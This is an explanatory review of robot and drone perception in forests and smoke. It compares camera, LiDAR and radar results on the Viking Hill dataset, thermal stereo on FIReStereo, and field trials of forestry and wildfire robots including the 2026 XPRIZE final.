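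Undergrowth hides objects from a camera and can also hide them from a radar that works well in smoke. Unlike smoke particles, leaves and stalks are at least as large as a vehicle radar's wavelength of about 4 mm, so they reflect and absorb the signal. Longer waves get through better. In an early experiment, a 2.2 GHz radar (wavelength about 14 cm) located a trunk behind two metres of dense undergrowth. Kubelka, Kotlyar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Viking Hill Dataset* that a working machine could hardly repeat the experiment, because the radar had to slide along a fixed path while nothing in the scene moved.

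Forestry machines also cover their own sensors with dirt, sawdust and bits of vegetation. Kubelka and colleagues expect this to affect radar least, since mud, dry snow or dust on its cover weakens the signal without blocking it. They haven't confirmed this yet but plan to test the sensors with sawdust and splashes of dirt.

Their recordings show how poor satellite positioning can be under trees. Even with a pair of precise receivers and corrections made afterwards, they reached sub-centimetre accuracy at only a few spots. Maps from two drives through the same wood differ by up to about 30 cm at the edges, roughly the width of a trunk.

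### The Viking Hill recordings

The Viking Hill dataset is apparently the first public forest dataset that lets researchers compare a camera, a LiDAR and a 4D imaging radar using the same labels. The site is a pine and birch wood near Örebro University in Sweden, on a Viking Age burial ground of about 140 by 180 m. The ground is bumpy, with overgrown stones as large as the robot.

Kubelka and colleagues steered a wheeled Clearpath Husky robot through the wood by remote control in May and June 2024, for about an hour each time. There was little undergrowth in May, but by June it often rose above the robot's sensors.

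The radar covers 80 degrees horizontally and 30 vertically, with a range of 42 m in the mode used. It can distinguish objects 1.25 degrees apart, or 22 cm apart at a distance of 10 m and 87 cm at 40 m. Each scan contains about 3,000 to 8,000 points, compared with about 33,000 for the LiDAR. The robot also carried a colour camera, an IMU and one of the satellite receivers.

Nobody can reliably pick out a trunk by eye in such sparse radar data, so the team built a detailed LiDAR map from each drive and drew boxes around trees, bushes, rocks, buildings and other objects. Software then transferred the labels to every LiDAR point, radar point and camera image. The map contains about 140 trees with distinct trunks and about 50 smaller trees and bushes. No people are labelled, but the team plans to include them in future recordings.

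### How well LiDAR and radar label a forest

The team trained one neural network on LiDAR points and another of the same type on radar points, then tested both on parts of the wood not used for training. The table gives the IoU for the five most relevant classes. For the last column, the network received five radar scans merged over about one metre of travel.

| Class | Share of labelled points | LiDAR | Radar, one scan | Radar, five scans |
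|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree canopy | 48.0% | 91.0% | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| Ground or grass | 38.9% | 98.4% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Tree trunk | 8.7% | 74.3% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Bush or small tree | 3.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 38.9% |
| Rock | 0.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If a network produces equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, an IoU of 74% means that it finds about 85% of the trunk points, and an IoU of 56% means about 72%. Radar is therefore useful for finding trunks only after scans are merged. Merging works for trees because they stand still, but a person walking at 1.5 m per second would be smeared over 1.5 m in the second that the five scans take.

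The radar network recognized no rocks. Rocks make up only about one labelled point in 800, so the network had few examples to learn from. Even so, a robot that mistook a large rock for ground could drive into it. The network also labelled some patches of ground as tree trunks. Near a tarmac road, mirror reflections like those described earlier produced ghost trees below the ground.

The radar and LiDAR scores aren't strictly comparable. Radar makes narrow objects look thicker than they are, so the team enlarged the radar trunk boxes to include points outside the real trunk. A radar score of 56% therefore doesn't mean that the robot can locate the trunk's true outline.

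An average over all trunks also hides differences between trees. The team estimated each trunk's diameter at a height of 1.3 m and calculated the LiDAR network's IoU separately for each tree.

| Trunk diameter | IoU in May | IoU in June |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 cm | 65.1% | 57.8% |
| 45 to 70 cm | 61.7% | 47.4% |
| Over 70 cm | 55.0% | 44.1% |

Thick trunks scored worst, although they are the biggest targets. Distance doesn't seem to be the reason, because the average distance was similar for all three groups. Kubelka and colleagues suggest that branches hide parts of the thick trunks, that the boxes around these trunks include forks and other material, or that the training data contained too few thick trunks. If the boxes are the reason, the network may be better than its score suggests. All three groups scored worse in June, probably because the undergrowth was taller.

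### What a second sensor adds when the camera misses a trunk

For the camera, the team used a trunk detector that other researchers had trained on a separate set of forest pictures. Those researchers had labelled only trees up to 10 m away, the usual reach of a harvester's crane, so the comparison is limited to that distance. From May to June, the camera detector's recall fell from 0.97 to 0.90, which means the share of missed trunks rose from 2.7% to 10%. Its precision was 0.95 in May and 0.96 in June.

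Kubelka and colleagues then checked how the LiDAR and radar networks had labelled the same trunks. They considered a trunk adequately labelled if the network assigned at least 70% of the points in its box to the trunk class. They counted each sighting separately, so one tree appears many times in the counts.

| | May, camera found trunk | May, camera missed it | June, camera found trunk | June, camera missed it |
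|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 19,300 | 545 | 12,451 | 1,379 |
| LiDAR labelled it adequately | 67% | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Radar labelled it adequately | 63% | 32% | 60% | 36% |
| LiDAR had no points on it | 14% | 16% | 4% | 3% |
| Radar had no points on it | 14% | 19% | 7% | 8% |

The camera missed 100 trunks for every 1,000 sightings in June. The LiDAR labelled 78 of those 100 adequately, leaving 22 that both it and the camera missed. The radar labelled 36 of the same 100, leaving 64.

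The radar labelled 60% of trunks adequately where the camera succeeded but only 36% where the camera failed, so the two sensors' failures partly coincide. Across all sightings, the radar labelled about 58% of trunks adequately. If its failures were independent of the camera's, both sensors would have missed only about 42 trunks per 1,000. The formula given earlier for correlated misses gives a correlation of only about 0.15, but this is enough to raise the number missed by both from 42 to 64.

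The LiDAR did no worse where the camera failed, as the same formula gives a correlation close to zero for these two sensors. This makes sense if harsh light caused many of the camera's misses, since light and shade hardly affect a LiDAR. Undergrowth affects all three sensors, but the LiDAR places about ten times as many points on a trunk as the radar does, so more of its points can reach the trunk through gaps between the leaves.

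Adding LiDAR and radar to the camera would leave at most 22 trunks per 1,000 unlabelled. The true figure could be much lower, but the published totals don't show how often both sensors failed on the same trunk.

### Why the comparison can't be read as a safety figure

The analysis counted some camera misses when the trunk was no longer in the picture. A box in the LiDAR map can be slightly wider than its trunk, so the edge of the box may still lie inside the picture after the trunk has left it. According to Kubelka and colleagues, this explains a significant share of the misses, especially in May. It also makes the radar look worse, because those trunks stand at the edge of the radar's view, where it records fewer points. The June figures are more informative because undergrowth and strong sunlight caused most of that month's misses.

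The sensors also had to meet different standards. The camera succeeded if its detection overlapped more than half the width of the trunk's box, while the LiDAR and radar had to label 70% of the points correctly. The camera's 90% and the LiDAR's 74% therefore don't show that the camera is the better sensor.

To avoid a collision, a robot may only need a sensor that registers something solid. In June, the LiDAR had at least one point in the box for 97% of the trunks that the camera missed, and the radar had one for 92%. These figures are too high, because some of the points probably came from leaves in front of the bark. But they suggest that the radar's main difficulty at short range was recognizing trunks, not getting an echo from them.

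The camera detector was trained on data from other forests, while the LiDAR and radar networks were trained on data from the test forest. Testing in a new forest would probably lower the LiDAR and radar scores more than the camera's.

Detection also depended on range. The LiDAR returned no usable trunk points beyond 30 m because surfaces in a forest reflect its light poorly. The radar still found trunks at that distance, though not reliably. The camera detector got worse beyond 10 m, but this is weak evidence about cameras in general because the detector had been trained only on nearby trees.

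The biggest limitation is that both drives took place at one site, without smoke or fog. Smoke would probably change the ranking, because it weakens the camera and the LiDAR but barely affects the radar. A robot in smoky June undergrowth might then depend on the radar, which labelled the fewest trunks. Nobody has measured this in the wood, and the results for people could be quite different from those for trunks.

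### What scores on other forest datasets can show

Kubelka and colleagues list DigiForests, WildScenes and GOOSE among the other datasets for training networks to label natural terrain, and note that none includes radar. The table compares them with Viking Hill and ForestSim, which consists of computer-generated images.

| Dataset | Data | Setting | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiForests | LiDAR | Forests recorded repeatedly over time | The network separates trees and their parts in clear scans |
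| WildScenes | Camera and LiDAR | Large natural areas | The network labels natural terrain |
| GOOSE | Camera and LiDAR | Varied outdoor terrain without clear structure | The network copes with more than one kind of terrain |
| ForestSim | Simulated camera pictures | 25 environments in several seasons | The network labels new pictures of scenes like those it trained on |
| Viking Hill | Camera, LiDAR and radar | One wood with low and high undergrowth | The network labels an unseen part of the same wood |

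None of these datasets was designed to test vision in smoke. A high score shows that a network can handle the shapes and textures of a forest, which is necessary for work in smoke, but it doesn't show how quickly performance falls as visibility drops.

ForestSim shows how much a score depends on the choice of test pictures. It contains 2,094 pictures with 20 classes, from grass and logs to vehicles. Wagle and colleagues tested 13 networks. The best, a large transformer, reached a mean IoU of 75% and labelled 93% of pixels correctly, while the weakest had a mean IoU of 59%. Mean IoU is lower than pixel accuracy here because it counts every class equally, including classes such as vehicles and poles that cover very few pixels.

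A simulated vehicle took pictures with three cameras at once, every five seconds, and Wagle and colleagues chose a random tenth of the pictures for testing. If the dataset includes all three pictures from a moment and one is used for testing, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The test therefore measures performance in familiar places, and the researchers leave tests in unfamiliar places to future work. The dataset also has no class for people, and nothing in its scenes moves.

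Simulation could supply smoke images with perfect labels. *WildfireX-SLAM* (2025) used a game engine to produce low-altitude drone images of burning forests, with a distance for every pixel and adjustable fire and weather. The images are useful for comparing mapping programs under identical conditions. But a program that works in simulated smoke may still fail in a real plume, just as the dehazing networks trained on artificial haze failed on real haze.

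### FIReStereo and thermal images in real smoke

*FIReStereo* (Dhrafani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the most substantial forest dataset with real smoke. It was designed to help small drones measure distances below the canopy when colour cameras and LiDAR fail in smoke or darkness. Two thermal cameras mounted 24.6 cm apart form a stereo pair, and a LiDAR measures the true distances in clear air. The team flew this equipment on a drone and also carried it by hand.

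The dataset contains 204,594 stereo thermal images from four locations, recorded by day and night, in rain and in smoke. The team made most of the smoky recordings with smoke pots designed for training. Another 54,015 images, about a quarter of the total, show flames, embers and smoke among dense trees during prescribed fires, which crews light deliberately and control. According to the paper, 58% of the image pairs contain smoke, but the recordings it lists as smoky make up 73% of the images, perhaps because some frames in those recordings are free of smoke.

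Only 35,706 images have true distances, all from clear air or rain. Smoke made the LiDAR too noisy to provide a reference. No recordings classed as dense trees have true distances, so accuracy was measured only in mixed and urban scenes.

The team trained five stereo networks on part of this clear-air and rain data and tested them on the rest. The pixel error is the average error in the shift between the two pictures. Serious errors are shifts wrong by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%.

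| Network | Pixel error, day | Pixel error, rainy night | Serious errors, overall | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-ACVNet | 1.24 | 1.60 | 8.3% | 42 ms |
| AANet | 1.25 | 1.59 | 8.2% | 153 ms |
| GwcNet | 1.25 | 1.61 | 8.2% | 191 ms |
| PSMNet | 1.26 | 1.67 | 8.4% | 259 ms |
| MobileStereoNet | 1.89 | 2.44 | 14.1% | 121 ms |

Fast-ACVNet was about as accurate as the best of the others and several times faster. A drone flying at 10 m per second covers 0.4 m while Fast-ACVNet processes a picture and 2.6 m while PSMNet does. The team measured these times on a desktop graphics card, so a drone's own computer may take longer.

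The stereo formula converts the pixel errors into distance errors. The lens and pixel size give a focal length of about 408 pixels, so an obstacle at the dataset's median distance of 7.4 m shifts by about 14 pixels between the two images. An error of 1.27 pixels would put it at 6.8 or 8.2 m. At 20 m, where the shift is only 5 pixels, the same error would put it at 16 or 27 m. A slow drone could avoid a large trunk nearby with this accuracy, but roughly one pixel in twelve has a serious error. A thin branch covers so few pixels that it could be missing from the depth map even when the average error is low.

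Dhrafani and colleagues ran Fast-ACVNet on smoky scenes that it hadn't trained on, including one with an overturned car. They had no true distances for these scenes, so the results can only be judged from pictures. Most of the smoke didn't show up in the thermal images, although the smoke pot and the hot trail beside it did. The team concludes that the networks generalize to smoke. The pictures make this plausible for cool smoke, but they can't show whether the error in smoke is 1.3 pixels or 5.

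The examples the team discusses come from smoke pots and darkness. The prescribed-fire recordings would be a harder test, because hot smoke and flames can interfere with thermal cameras. To measure accuracy in smoke, researchers could map a site with LiDAR before the smoke arrives and then compare the network's distance estimates with that map. This would work for trunks and rocks, but not for moving people or burning branches.

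FIReStereo appears to have no public successor that combines stereo thermal images, forest smoke and true distances. SmokeSeer, which uses drone video and shares a co-author with FIReStereo, also had no scores for real smoke. Spice (2024) reports that the Carnegie Mellon group behind FIReStereo is also working on how a drone below the canopy should choose the most informative path.

### Detecting smoke is different from seeing through it

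Much of the research on drones and forest fires is about detecting smoke. A network for that task does well when the plume is thick and easy to see, which is when a robot's camera shows the least of what is behind it. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke*, for example, includes footage of four controlled burns in Finnish forests, but its labels mark only the smoke, not any firefighters inside it.

*Obscured Wildfire Flame Detection by Spatio-temporal Analysis of Smoke Patterns* (2026) describes a network for detecting flames hidden by thick smoke in ordinary colour video from a drone hovering over a prescribed fire. The network infers where the fire is from changes in the smoke over a sequence of frames. Using more frames at lower resolution worked better than using the same number at every resolution, and took less computation.

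This method could save a fire service from buying thermal cameras for every drone. It works because a flame shapes the smoke above it. A person or a fallen trunk barely affects the smoke, so the method wouldn't help a robot avoid them.

Thermal images can show hot areas even when smoke hides the flames. *WildFireVQA* (2026) uses paired colour and thermal drone images from three prescribed burns in the FLAME 3 dataset, with a temperature for every pixel. The benchmark tests how well AI models answer questions about a fire, not whether they find people or obstacles. The paper also mentions WIT-UAS, an earlier dataset that is more relevant to safety because it covers crew and vehicles at prescribed fires. The work on that dataset found that the fire itself caused false detections.

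### Forestry robots at work

*DigiForest* (Camurri, Tomelleri and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete recent trials of forestry robots, in which a European project tested walking robots, drones and a small harvester in forests in Finland, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

The walking robot surveys trees largely by itself. An operator marks an area on a screen, and the software plans parallel lanes through it. The robot follows the lanes, avoids obstacles and measures trunks. It covered one hectare in 20 to 30 minutes and estimated trunk diameters to within 2 to 3 cm. Tall, dense undergrowth stops it, so small drones survey those areas. The drones can fly for only 8 to 15 minutes.

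The harvester weighs 4.5 tonnes, compared with 15 to 20 tonnes for conventional machines, and is meant to damage the soil less. It is semi-autonomous and can drive to a tree using a map from the other robots, but a person decides which trees to cut and authorizes the cut once the machine is in position.

These field trials of surveying and harvesting succeeded, but they did not test vision in smoke. The walking robot relies on LiDAR to track its position, and one of the drones relies on cameras and an IMU, so smoke could disrupt both. *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025) describes another survey drone that flies under the canopy without satellite positioning. It uses a single stereo camera, which keeps it light but leaves it no second kind of sensor to use in smoke.

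### Wildfire drones and robots in 2026

US agencies already use drones to map fires and ignite planned burns, but the clearest benefit for crews comes after the flames die down. Grist's *how drones and ai are changing the way we fight wildfires* reports that firefighters used to check burned ground by hand for heat that could restart a fire, which could take days. Now a supervisor can read a thermal map from a drone and send crews only to the hot spots. A person interprets the image, and the drone doesn't have to recognize anyone on the ground.

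Aspen, Colorado, is preparing to use drones that drop foam. The drones, made by Seneca, are about 3 by 3.7 m, and five of them together can carry 500 to 1,000 gallons (about 1,900 to 3,800 litres) of finished foam. Their sensors and AI software calculate distance and wind speed to aim the drop. But NPR's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026) describes a firefighter controlling the drone in training, and someone must keep it in sight at all times. Dense smoke between that person and the drone would be a problem even if the drone's sensors could see through it.

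So far, Seneca's drones have operated only on prescribed burns in California, with help from the company's staff. Aspen's fire department could start using them independently in 2027. Joe Stutler, a firefighter with almost 60 years' experience who isn't connected with either organization, supports the technology but told NPR he hadn't seen any results.

The hardest public test of autonomous firefighting took place in Alaska in June 2026, at the final of an XPRIZE Foundation competition. According to Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE*, drones or robots had 10 minutes to find and put out a fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, without attacking a decoy such as a barbecue or campfire. A drone flying at 30 m per second and searching a strip 1 km wide would cover only 18 square kilometres in that time. A team would need more than 50 such drones to search the whole area, or sensors that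 could spot smoke from far away.

The contest began with 29 qualified teams. XPRIZE selected five finalists after a semifinal, and withdrawals left three. One of them, the defence company Anduril, failed to detect either of its first two test fires and chose to try a third time. No team won the grand prize, although Anduril received $2.2 million. XPRIZE (2026) awarded a total of $4.55 million from the $11 million competition.

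Anduril's two misses show that finding a small fire in a huge area is still difficult, even for a well-funded team. They provide little evidence about seeing through smoke, because the task was to find a fire and ignore decoys, not to detect people or trees behind a plume. Mouallem also reports equipment and regulatory problems among the finalists, so the withdrawals don't measure how well their sensors worked.

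Other designs don't have field results yet. *Thermal RGB Fusion for Micro-UAV Wildfire Perimeter Tracking with Minimal Comms*, the design for small drones that follow a fire's edge, sets out tests with smoke, satellite dropouts and up to 20% of radio messages lost, but leaves the results to a later study.

Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* describes the RS3 and similar ground robots as human-operated. Remote control suits much of the work because an operator can use the robot's camera to aim a hose from a safe distance. But smoke can also block a remote operator's view. There seems to be no public count of how many wildfire missions are remotely piloted, or of how often smoke forces an operator to turn back. Fire services could collect both figures from their flight logs.
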